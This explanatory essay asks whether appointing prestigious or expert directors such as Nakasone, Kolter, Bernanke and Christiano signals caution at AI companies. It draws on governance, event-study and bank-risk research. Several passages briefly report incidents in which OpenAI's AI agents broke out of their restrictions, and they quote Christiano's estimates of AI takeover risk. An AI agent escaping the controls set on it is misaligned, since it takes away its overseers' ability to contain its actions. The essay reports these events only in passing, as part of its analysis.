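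An older argument for treating an appointment as a signal rests on the director's reputation rather than their power over the company. The management scholar Trevis Certo made it in 2003 about companies selling shares for the first time. Investors know little about such a company, but they can see that a prestigious person has joined its board. That person would presumably avoid a company likely to damage their reputation.

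*You Are Known by the Directors You Keep* (Deutsch and Ross, 2003) models this formally. A young company needs the trust of outsiders, who gain by dealing with a good company and lose by dealing with a bad one. A candidate director learns which kind it is and decides whether to join. Directors who join a bad company lose their reputation once the truth comes out, so they demand compensation for that loss on top of their usual fee.

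Suppose, as a made-up example, that outsiders' trust is worth 10 to a bad company, the candidate's usual fee is 4, and the candidate's reputation is worth 6. The good company pays 4. The bad company would have to pay 10, the fee plus the value of the reputation, so it would gain nothing and doesn't try. A reputation worth 6 is therefore just enough to deter it. A more famous director would charge more without making the signal more credible, so Deutsch and Ross advise companies against simply hiring the most reputable director available.

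The model also covers the case in which bad companies make more money than good ones. This is plausible for AI, where a company that skips tests can launch sooner. A careless company can then outspend a careful one on directors' fees or anything else, so spending can't prove that a company is careful, and a director's reputation may be the only signal left.

Appointing a respected director is a credible signal only about the areas in which the director earned that respect. Deutsch and Ross mention that Exxon appointed a well-known oceanographer and ecologist to its board. Such a scientist could lose the respect of other environmental scientists over an oil spill, but not over weak quarterly earnings. Companies that want to reassure several audiences may therefore need several directors with different reputations.

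The argument has a weak point: the director must be able to learn the truth, and must lose something by being wrong.

Deutsch and Ross account for the difficulty of judging a company by letting the directors in their model make mistakes. If half of all companies are good and directors judge them correctly 80% of the time, 80% of the companies that recruit a reputable director are good. If directors are right only 55% of the time, their appointments add almost nothing to what outsiders already believed, and in the model their reputations can stop mattering.

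Even the 80% figure assumes that all candidates would reach the same verdict, so asking more people wouldn't help a careless company. In practice, a company can keep asking until somebody accepts. Suppose a careless company approaches up to five people, each of whom independently has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a careful one. It has a 67% chance of fooling at least one of them. Careful companies nearly always find somebody, so the share of careful companies among those with a reputable director falls from 80% to about 60%. Outsiders usually hear only about the person who accepted.

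Information rights therefore matter for the signal as well as for oversight. Deutsch and Ross advise companies to give directors good information about the business, because outsiders have little reason to rely on an endorsement from someone who couldn't examine it. But a candidate for an AI company's board can learn only a limited amount before joining. Access to test results after joining improves the signal only if the director is prepared to resign over them.

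Some evidence suggests that directors are penalized for being wrong. *Reputation incentives of independent directors* (2013) lists studies in which directors lost board seats after dividend cuts, shareholder lawsuits or scandals over backdated stock options. These are all financial events that leave a public record, whereas if a board accepts a worrying safety test result and no harm follows, nobody outside will know. The penalty also works only on people who want more board seats, and many celebrated appointees don't need them. Paying directors in shares can weaken it further, as Deutsch and Ross point out, because the gain from a rising share price may make up for a damaged reputation. Anthropic's ban on trustees holding equity helps with this problem.

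### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies diplomacy's theory of costly signals to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote the brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Toner was then a director of OpenAI, and the brief led to a dispute there. The brief uses four kinds of cost from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what happens later.

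| | The cost falls either way | The cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| The sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

A company ties its hands by making a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models before release. Sunk costs, such as money spent on a testing facility, can't be recovered whatever the company does next. Installment costs, such as continuing checks on AI systems, fall due over time. Anthropic's early decision to hold back its model Claude until another company had released something similar is also an installment cost, according to the brief. Reducible costs come first, but the company can recover them later by acting as it said it would. For example, research on making models easier to interpret costs money now, but a company recovers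 that cost if it actually inspects its models.

Quek tested how persuasive each kind is in four experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one of two imaginary countries in a territorial dispute had threatened war, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when it was low.

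This evidence suggests that people aren't persuaded by every signal that requires a sacrifice. But Quek told participants how much the sender had given up, and nobody tells the public what an AI company gives up when it appoints a director. People may therefore see a famous appointee as a serious commitment even when the company gave up little. The experiments also measured what people believe, not whether they are right.

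An appointment by itself costs a company very little, since the search and the fee are trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The greater burden comes later, as the director asks for documents, argues for delays and occasionally wins. Quek warns that a sender can stop accepting ongoing demands of this sort, and that it may have to bind itself before anyone believes it will continue. OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general bind it in this way, because it can't quietly withdraw the powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had a similar feature, because the majority that shareholders needed to override the Trust grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

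### Nakasone, Kolter and Bernanke

Paul Nakasone, the retired general on both of OpenAI's boards, could make the company spend more and move more slowly by insisting on tighter security. That burden would be greater for a company with lax security, which would have more to fix, and this makes the appointment a more credible signal. But a former head of the National Security Agency probably also reassures government customers and officials, so even a careless company that wants their business has reason to appoint one. His appointment is therefore weak evidence of caution about anything except theft and hacking.

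On theft and hacking, though, Nakasone has more of his reputation at stake than most directors do, because a breach is easy to see and falls within his field. In November 2026 his fellow director Paul Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Intrusions like these should damage Nakasone's reputation if it is to guarantee anything. But outsiders don't know whether he had warned about the weakness, lost an argument over it or never heard of it, so they can't fairly hold the breaches against him, and his reputation guarantees less as a result.

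OpenAI could lose much more from Zico Kolter's appointment, because he chairs the committee that can stop a release. He also risks his reputation among other researchers who study attacks on AI models. They can judge his decisions by testing whether the safeguards hold on what OpenAI releases.

Outsiders can't see how he used his position. By September 2026 he had said nothing in public about a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their restrictions, and OpenAI had not replied when TechCrunch asked about his view (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, in Ukrainian). Confidentiality may well explain his silence, and a chair who argues in private may achieve more. But his reputation is at risk only if outsiders can connect him with particular decisions, and silence makes that harder.

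Ben Bernanke, who joined Anthropic's Trust in July 2026, is the most famous of the four and probably constrains his company the least. Trustees can't stop a launch, and when he joined, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said he would help anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. Even a company that was careless about risk would have little reason to avoid advice on those subjects.

But the benefit was large. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) connected the appointment with regulators' fears that Anthropic's Mythos model could threaten the banking system, and described it as a bid for credibility on that subject. Four months later, the company sold shares to the public. When B is high and costs are low for everyone, the worked example predicts pooling, which means that many companies in Anthropic's position would have been glad to have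 him, whether or not they were careful.

However, the article also argues that a name like Bernanke's makes it more embarrassing to ignore the trustees. This is a modest case of tied hands, since the financial press would widely report his resignation if he left in protest. He also has an enormous reputation, but he earned it in economics and central banking. If Anthropic misjudged a test for biological risks, he would lose little standing among economists, and nobody would have expected him to catch the mistake.

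It is also unclear whose signal Bernanke's appointment was. In Spence's model, the party with the hidden quality chooses the signal. But the other trustees chose Bernanke, so his selection reveals their preferences at least as much as management's. Anthropic's own signal was its decision to give the trustees that choice. This decision constrains management more than any single appointment does, because a management that later became careless could not pick friendlier trustees.

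### Was Christiano an expensive choice?

OpenAI knew Christiano's views on AI risk when it appointed him to its board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He described these numbers as his own beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Few companies in any industry appoint a director who publicly criticizes them like this on the day of the announcement.

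He became more outspoken after he joined. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Newsweek put that warning in a headline that identified him as an OpenAI board member (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He also compared the odds of a takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*).

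In a podcast published a few days later, he said that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. This may not be the same event as in his September estimate of 4%, but his public estimates were clearly rising while he sat on the board. He also said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, which he thought would take months, possibly a year. Constantin notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. But better algorithms are a large part of what OpenAI sells, and regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can quote him despite the disclaimer.

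These are installment costs, and OpenAI can't easily end them. If the Foundation dropped him, the news would damage OpenAI more than another lecture from him would. He would also hurt a company that meant to race ahead more than one prepared to slow down, because he has a vote on the committee that can halt a release and has already said publicly why he might vote to halt one. Spence's model requires this difference between the two kinds of company.

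The appointment is a weaker signal because OpenAI was only weeks from its deadline for having two Foundation directors who were not on the PBC's board, so it had little choice but to appoint an outsider. Choosing Christiano is still informative, because OpenAI could have appointed someone less outspoken.

The benefit to OpenAI was also unusually high. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), he joined while the company faced scrutiny over the agents that had escaped its control, and the day after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at what he saw as irresponsible development. A company in that position gains more from appointing a known critic than a known supporter. The OpenAI Foundation advertised his independence, calling him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate."

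The publicity may also hurt OpenAI less than one might expect from the headlines. Christiano mostly criticizes the whole industry, and he named Anthropic as well when he complained about security, so a customer frightened by his lectures has no particular reason to move to a rival. He also has only one of the committee's five votes, so he needs two colleagues to stop anything.

Christiano wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular." In Deutsch and Ross's terms, he has tried to avoid staking his reputation on the company. If OpenAI causes a disaster, he can say that he predicted one. But he added that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took the risks, which is a form of praise, and Wilkins argues that serving on the board undermines his warnings. So he still stakes some credibility, mainly with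 people who think anyone with his beliefs should refuse to take part.

Christiano wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce risk if it rose to the occasion. Someone with that motive may prefer a company that needs a lot of improvement, as a good turnaround manager prefers a company in trouble. His acceptance shows that he thought he could be useful, which he could also have thought about a careless company. This undercuts the usual argument about prestige, which assumes that good directors avoid bad companies.

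The appointment is moderate evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept some restraint, and better evidence than Nakasone's or Bernanke's. Suppose a careful company under the same pressure would be twice as likely as a careless one to choose such an outspoken critic. An outsider who gave OpenAI a 50% chance of being careful should then raise it to about 67%. The factor of two is a guess, and someone who thinks OpenAI mainly wanted to quiet its critics could reasonably put it closer to one. Christiano himself advises judging OpenAI and every other AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

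## Do famous directors change a company, or only how it is seen?

When a listed company appoints a famous director, investors react within days by buying or selling its shares. Economists have studied directors using the resulting price movements, and by tracking whether companies did better over the following years. The price movements mostly reflect how investors see the company, while later profits and decisions are better evidence of whether it changed.

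### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moves, beyond what the market explains, when news such as an appointment comes out. The researcher first estimates the share's beta, which is how strongly it usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise by 1.5% when the market rises by 1%. The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus the return expected from its beta and the market's movement that day.

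The table shows an invented company with a beta of 1.5. It ignores the interest on safe assets, which hardly matters over three days.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Announcement | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| After the announcement | −0.2% | −0.3% | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| Total | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

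The shares rose by 2.8%, but the market accounts for 1.8 points of that, which leaves 1 point for the appointment. If the company was worth $10 billion, investors valued the news at about $100 million. The period measured includes the day before the announcement in case the news leaked, and the day after in case some investors were slow to react.

A single result like this means little, because other news moves share prices too. In the British study of directors with royal honours by Khedar and colleagues, the average abnormal return over three days was 0.5%. Their test statistic implies that individual appointments typically varied around that average by about 3.4 percentage points. Averaging over 375 appointments reduces the typical error to about 0.18 points, so the 0.5% can be distinguished from chance variation.

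Even a reliable rise in share price would not distinguish between the conduct, selection and reputation hypotheses, because investors could welcome an appointment for any of those reasons. Researchers cannot run this test on the appointments of Paul Nakasone, Ben Bernanke or Paul Christiano, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when they joined.

### Athletes, award winners and knights

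In *Reaching for the stars* (2011), Ferris, Kim and colleagues studied more than 700 appointments of celebrities, including politicians and athletes, to company boards between 1985 and 2006. When companies announced the appointments, their share prices rose by more than the market explained, and the companies also did well over the next one, two and three years. The Wall Street Journal's *The Human Victory Cigar* (2010) gives the example of Lynn Swann, a former American football player who sat on the board of the food company Heinz.

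The study attributes the gains to visibility. It relies on the economist Robert Merton's 1987 theory, in which investors buy shares only in companies they know about. A company that becomes better known attracts more buyers, so its share price rises even if nobody runs it any differently. This explanation fits the reputation hypothesis almost entirely. Stephen Ferris told the Journal that his team had yet to study how active celebrities are on boards, or whether they change a board's culture. He wondered, for instance, whether other directors would speak up less after a former president joined.

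Celebrities differ from other directors in many ways besides fame, so it is hard to know what investors are reacting to. *The value of director reputation* (Gogolin, Cummins and Dowling, 2018) reduces this problem by comparing directors who had already won an award for chief executives, from magazines such as *Forbes* and *Business Week*, with directors who would win one later. The sample covers 238 directors and 432 board appointments. The paper reports a "reputation premium" of about 2%, worth roughly $600 million to the average company in the sample.

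That headline overstates what an award adds. *The value of reputation in outside director appointments*, another version of the paper, reports a typical regression in which having won an award lowers the expected reaction by 1.26 points and being a sitting chief executive lowers it by 1.42. A director who is both gets an extra 2.09 points, which is the reported premium. For a sitting chief executive, an award therefore raises the expected reaction by 2.09 − 1.26 = 0.83 points. When Gogolin and colleagues looked only at sitting chief executives, they found a premium of about 1%, which is the better number to remember. Winning further awards made no difference.

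Khedar and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain between 2003 and 2020. When a board appointed its first director with an honour, the company's shares had an average abnormal return of 1.01%. When the board already had one, the average was 0.24%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that investors value only the first appointment. That is a little too strong, because a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference between the two averages is of borderline statistical significance.

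If the pattern holds up, it suggests that investors treat an honour partly as a badge, because a second badge adds little, whereas a second diligent director should still catch some things that the first one missed. The reaction was also much larger at small companies (1.79%), which investors usually know less about, than at large ones (0.22%). But investors reacted most strongly where one person was both chair and chief executive, which Khedar and colleagues interpret as investors expecting the new director to keep that person in check. This last result is based on only 18 appointments.

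The British study also looked at return on assets, a company's annual profit as a share of what it owns. It compared the second and third years before an appointment with the three years after it, for 151 directors with honours and a control group without them. Companies that appointed a director with an honour improved by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points more than the others. When that director was the first on the board to have an honour, the difference was 2.7 to 4.3 points.

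These effects are suspiciously large. Return on assets averaged about 6% at the companies that appointed such directors, so even the smaller estimates imply that one part-time director raised profits by about a third. The researchers also tried an instrumental variable, something that makes an appointment more likely but affects profits in no other way. They used the share of companies in the same industry that appoint directors with honours, and estimated a gain of 14.3 percentage points, more than twice the average return. The instrument probably reflects something else about those industries, such as a run of good years, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can test whether it affects profits only through appointments.

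### Why the long-run results disagree

| Study | Who counts as famous | Period | Later outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferris and colleagues | Celebrities, including athletes and politicians | 1985–2006 | Performance over one to three years | Better |
| Gogolin and colleagues (longer version) | Winners of chief executive awards | 1977–2015 | Share returns over one to three years | No clear change |
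| Khedar and colleagues | Holders of British honours | 2003–2019 | Return on assets over three years | Better |

The two lower rows conflict less than they seem to. If investors judge a director correctly in the first few days, the share price will include everything the director will add. Later share returns should be ordinary, even if the director is superb and profits rise. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* (von Meyerinck, Oesch and Schmid, 2016) uses this argument to justify looking only at announcements. The longer version of the awards study therefore goes too far in treating ordinary returns as a reason to doubt that star directors help. By the same logic, the later gains in the celebrity study mean either that investors underestimated celebrities at first or that something else lifted those companies.

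The awards study could also have missed a substantial effect. Its long-run test covers 108 appointments of award-winning sitting chief executives, whose companies beat expectations by an average of 0.13% a month over three years. The margin of error runs from about −0.2% to +0.5% a month, which over three years is a range from about 8% below expectations to about 18% above.

Khedar and colleagues matched companies to a control group on industry, size and past performance, but outside researchers can't match on what a candidate learns in private before accepting a board seat. A distinguished candidate who asks careful questions may choose a company that is about to recover, and its profits would then rise without the new director's help.

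The three studies also measure different kinds of fame. A royal honour usually recognizes long service, while a magazine award tends to follow a few very good years, which may not last. Khedar and colleagues cite research showing that award-winning chief executives later did worse at their own companies and spent more time writing books and sitting on other boards. An athlete may bring publicity without any business experience.

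Changes in a company's decisions are more direct evidence of a director's influence than changes in its profits. *Director prestige, firm performance, value, and risk*, a Cranfield University thesis that includes the British honours study, found that companies made fewer acquisitions after appointing a director with an honour, especially outside their main line of business. They also held more cash and scored lower on the thesis's measure of risk. The thesis attributes these changes to closer monitoring by the new directors. The findings support the conduct hypothesis better than any share price does, although a company might recruit an establishment figure because it has already decided to be more cautious.

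### Fame compared with industry experience

Investors also welcome directors with experience in the company's industry. Von Meyerinck and colleagues studied 688 outside directors who joined the boards of S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2010. The average appointment moved the share price by only about 0.08% over two days. Returns were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher when the new director had industry experience than when they didn't.

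The premium for a director with a British honour over a similar director without one was about the same size, at 0.4 to 0.7 points depending on the method. The studies cover different countries and companies, so they don't show which quality investors prefer. Investors evidently don't pay for fame alone, but an outsider can't tell from a price rise which of the two qualities they were paying for.

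The researchers also examined the deaths of 200 directors, who held 280 board seats between them. Share prices fell further when the director who died had industry experience. A company doesn't choose when a director dies, but it did choose the director, and von Meyerinck and colleagues say they can't rule out that the way companies and directors are matched explains their results. The price changes also reflect investors' views of such directors, which may differ from the directors' effect on risk.

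Investors at least behave as though directors matter. Stern, in *Learning About Directors*, estimates that uncertainty about governance accounts for about 10% of the volatility of a company's share price when a new director joins. If investors thought all directors were only for show, they would have little reason to wonder how good the new one was.

### Too many boards

Famous people are invited to join many boards, and each one they join leaves less time for the others. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004), Fich and Shivdasani studied 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called an outside director busy if that person sat on three or more boards, and a board busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. About a fifth of the companies had busy boards.

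Return on assets was only 0.24 percentage points lower at companies with busy boards, but the effect on oversight was more worrying. Boards with mostly independent directors are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when results are poor. Where most of those directors were busy, the link between poor results and dismissal disappeared, and the boards behaved like insider-dominated ones.

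Elaine Chao sat on six company boards when news broke in December 2000 that she would be nominated to George W. Bush's cabinet, which meant giving up all six seats. The shares of all six companies rose, with an average abnormal return of 3.8% over two days. Fich and Shivdasani caution that the shares may have risen because investors hoped a friend in the cabinet would help the companies.

Researchers disagree about busy boards, partly because they measure busyness differently. Fich and Shivdasani found no effect using the average number of board seats per director, because a few people with many seats distort the average. *Going Overboard?* attributes the conflicting results to differences in samples and methods, and finds that, on balance, busy boards are associated with worse performance.

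The problem has probably become less common. Outside directors in the 1990s sample held an average of 3.1 board seats, compared with 2.1 for independent directors of S&P 500 companies in 2025. Adoption of limits on how many boards a director may join also grew by 26% in the S&P 500 between 2020 and 2025, according to *The Evolution of Overboarding Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

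*Busy Boards, Delegated Decision‐Making, and Misreporting* (Ramchandani and Lilge, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which the board has formal authority over a decision partway through a project. A busy board is likely to hand that decision to the chief executive, while a board with more time is likely to keep it. If its directors are short of time, an AI company's board could likewise hold a veto over releases but leave every release decision to management.

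### Where directors spend their effort

Directors don't divide their time evenly among their boards, so the number of seats they hold doesn't show how much time each company gets. *Independent director incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2013) ranked each director's seats by prestige, measured by the company's market value, using data on the 1,500 companies in a broad S&P index from 1997 to 2006. Directors missed more than a quarter of meetings in 2.1% of cases at their most prestigious company and 3.1% at their least prestigious.

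The gap in attendance is small, but prestige seems to cause it. Masulis and Mobbs looked at cases in which one of a director's companies shrank, which moved another up the director's ranking even though it had grown little. The director's attendance at the second company's board meetings then improved. Directors were also quicker to leave their less prestigious boards when performance fell. At companies that more directors ranked highly, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results.

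For most directors, a seat at OpenAI or Anthropic is probably among the most prestigious they will ever hold, so they are unlikely to neglect it for a more prestigious board. Trouble at a director's main job is a more realistic concern. W. P. Carey News' *When asking a busy person can backfire* describes a study of 8,169 executives who sat on other companies' boards between 1996 and 2016. They were more likely to miss board meetings when their own employer's shares were among the worst-performing fifth. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis while serving on Anthropic's board, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora while serving on OpenAI's, could both face this conflict if a crisis at their own company coincided with a difficult launch at the AI company.

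### Deference among the eminent

Directors can also attend every meeting and still not challenge each other. According to *When elites forget their duties* (Oehmichen, Braun and colleagues, 2017), prestigious directors often belong to the same circle as the executives they oversee and may fear losing their place in it if they are too strict. The study covered companies in 15 countries from 2005 to 2014 and counted directors as prestigious if they also held board seats or executive jobs at other large companies. Overall, companies with prestigious boards performed better, but this advantage was smaller in countries with more exclusive business elites, whose members came from similar social backgrounds.

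The management professor Nada Kakabadse made a similar argument in Board Agenda's *The hidden risk of prestigious boards* (2026). Kakabadse wrote that prestigious appointments tend to lift share prices, and that a respected director may be better placed to stand up to a chief executive. But Kakabadse also argued that directors soften or avoid difficult conversations because questioning another respected person is socially risky. The article is a commentary without new data, and earlier British research was more reassuring. *The role of prestige and networks in outside director appointment* (Kirchmaier and Kollo, 2006) found no evidence that directors' prestige or shared social networks worked against shareholders.

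Christiano has publicly criticized the AI industry, so he is unlikely to defer in this way. The worry is more plausible for directors who have spent decades among chief executives and investors, as many at both companies have.

### Shareholders' gains and other people's losses

Almost all of this research measures benefits to shareholders. Those benefits are a reasonable guide to how well a director of an ordinary retailer does the job, but a poor guide to how well an AI company manages risk, because much of the harm a dangerous model could do would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

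Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $2 billion by skipping a safety test and launching early. Skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The company can't pay more than it is worth, so shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, and a 1% chance of that costs them $1 billion on average. After the extra $2 billion in earnings, they still gain $1 billion on average. Everyone else would bear the remaining $400 billion, an average loss of $4 billion.

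If investors understood all this, the share price would rise by about 1% when the company announced a director who would let the launch go ahead. That is roughly the premium researchers found for award-winning chief executives and for a board's first director with an honour. Announcing a director who would insist on the test would bring no such gain, and the price would fall if investors had already expected the early launch.

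The interests of shareholders and the public partly overlap, since accidents also hurt shareholders through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The lower financial risk that the Cranfield thesis found may sometimes go with greater care in general. But a company can hold plenty of cash and avoid rash acquisitions while releasing models it has barely tested.

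## Do directors with relevant expertise reduce risk?

An expert director may notice a problem that other directors would miss. Researchers have tested whether this makes companies safer by comparing boards with and without such experts, mostly in banking, accounting and computer security. Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis. Companies with accounting experts on their boards tend to publish more reliable accounts. Studies of security expertise have had conflicting results.

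### Financial experts at banks

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. Many reformers had complained after the crisis that too few bank directors understood finance.

An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), covers 193 to 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008. All had more than $1 billion in assets, and most were commercial banks. The paper counts directors as financial experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job at another kind of company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Even by this broad definition, only 22%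 of independent directors were experts in 2003 and 27% in 2008. More than a fifth of the institutions had no expert, and JPMorgan Chase had two among its twelve independent directors.

Before the crisis, share prices swung more from day to day at institutions with more experts on their boards. Larger banks with more experts also held less Tier 1 capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They didn't lend more against property, which is surprising because the crisis began in housing. Minton and colleagues suggest that boards may have more say over how a bank funds itself than over which loans it makes.

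Between January 2007 and December 2008, the average institution's shares fell by 40%. Among larger banks, the paper's estimates imply that shares fell about 4.8 percentage points further at banks with one extra expert for every ten independent directors. Adjusting for differences in lending, deposits and mortgage securities reduces this to about 3.8 points. With the same adjustments, there is no clear link in the full sample, so the finding depends on roughly a hundred large banks.

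### Why experts might favor risk

One explanation is that the experts did their job, which was to serve shareholders. A bank's shareholders own whatever is left after it repays its depositors. Suppose a bank has $100 million, with $90 million from depositors and $10 million from shareholders. A safe strategy turns the total into $105 million, leaving shareholders with $15 million. A risky strategy produces either $130 million or $70 million, with equal odds. It earns less on average, but shareholders get $40 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of $20 million.

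When the risky strategy fails, deposit insurance covers the missing $20 million. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest from a reckless bank. A director who understands both strategies and cares only about shareholders should choose the risky one, but a director who doesn't understand it might block it.

The share prices fit this explanation. In 2006, before the crisis, institutions with more financial experts had better returns. Institutions with a higher proportion of independent directors had less volatile shares, perhaps because those directors also paid attention to regulators. But the evidence on independence is mixed. *Why Bank Governance Is Different*, a review by Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011), concluded that banks with less independent boards lost less in the crisis, on average.

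Another possibility is that experts are too comfortable with risks they know well. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better, which the paper attributes to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on those boards. Cooperative banks belong to their members, who can't sell their shares on a stock exchange for a profit, so shareholder pressure is a less convincing explanation for them.

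Banks that wanted to take risks may have recruited people who understood complicated investments. Minton and colleagues reject one version of this idea, in which powerful chief executives chose experts who would approve whatever they proposed. But they can't rule out the idea entirely, because boards changed too little during those years to compare each bank with itself over time. They concede that an appetite for risk might explain both the experts and the losses. If so, those banks might even have done worse without their experts.

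The results also depend on how a study defines an expert. Minton and colleagues mention another study of banks in the crisis that measured directors' years of banking experience and reached very different results. Only 12% of the experts in Minton and colleagues' sample were commercial bankers. Their work is a good reason to doubt that financial expertise automatically makes a bank safer, but it is weak evidence that it makes a bank more dangerous.

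### Risk officers with real authority

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored how 72 of the largest listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) organized their risk management. These companies held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer, including how important that person was within the company. The other two measure whether members of the board committee that oversaw risk had financial expertise and how often the committee met.

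The study opens by quoting Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve and now an Anthropic trustee. He observed that senior managers at some firms hadn't realized how exposed their firms were to risky mortgages, because some of the exposure was in separate vehicles and complex securities. A strong risk officer should find such exposures and have enough standing to make traders reduce them.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, which is how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days (about 13 days a year). The average fall was 4.7%. Banks whose risk management was one standard deviation stronger before the crisis, a typical gap between banks, had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, an improvement of the same size within a single bank was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent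 to a fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

In the crisis years, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans came mainly from the two parts of the score that describe the board's committee. Financial expertise was therefore associated with smaller losses among the people responsible for watching risk, but with larger losses on boards in general. This would make sense if experts adopt the goals of the job they hold. This reading is tentative because when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither the officer's standing nor the committee's quality alone had a clear link to tail risk.

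In the same study, banks whose independent directors had more experience in finance tended to have weaker risk management. Perhaps these directors trusted their own judgment and saw less need for a powerful risk officer. If so, recruiting experts could raise risk by making other safeguards seem unnecessary.

Careful banks may simply choose both strong risk officers and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks that had suffered most had weaker risk management in the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. Banks seem to keep their habits even after large losses.

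To address this problem, they used an instrumental variable: how much other banks of similar size had improved their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own culture shouldn't affect what its peers do, so improvements it made along with them are less likely to reflect that culture. The results held up. But banks of similar size also share other influences, such as changes in regulation, so the method doesn't completely solve the problem.

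A chief risk officer can also increase risk. The sociologist Kim Pernell and colleagues studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto. Banks with a chief risk officer used far more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives, but not more of the older, safer kinds. JPMorgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold from then to 2008.

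*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) suggests two reasons why banks with chief risk officers had trouble with derivatives. Risk officers had come to see their job as getting the best return for the risk taken, rather than preventing a catastrophe. Their appointment may also have led trading managers to police themselves less, because somebody else was now in charge of risk. Pernell acknowledges that it is puzzling that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers and had much less trouble with derivatives.

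### When the law requires a risk expert

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, created a fairer test. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee that included at least one expert in risk management. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Many banks already had both, but others made these changes because the law required them, so the changes depended less on the banks' own attitude to risk.

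*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses this law to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. One of its methods, difference-in-differences, compares the change in risk at banks that had to create a committee or appoint an officer with the change at banks that already complied. For example, if daily share price volatility fell by one percentage point in both groups, from 3% to 2% in the first and from 2.8% to 1.8% in the second, the new committees and officers would seem to have had no effect.

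The researchers also used a regression discontinuity, which compares banks with assets just above a legal threshold to banks just below it. These banks should be alike except that the law applies only to the larger ones. But to find enough banks, the researchers had to include those with assets of $3 billion to $17 billion around the lower threshold and $20 billion to $80 billion around the higher one. A $17 billion bank may differ from a $3 billion bank in many ways besides its risk committee.

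Neither method showed that risk committees or chief risk officers reduced risk. Difference-in-differences gave weak evidence that the officers increased it. Bank risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons.

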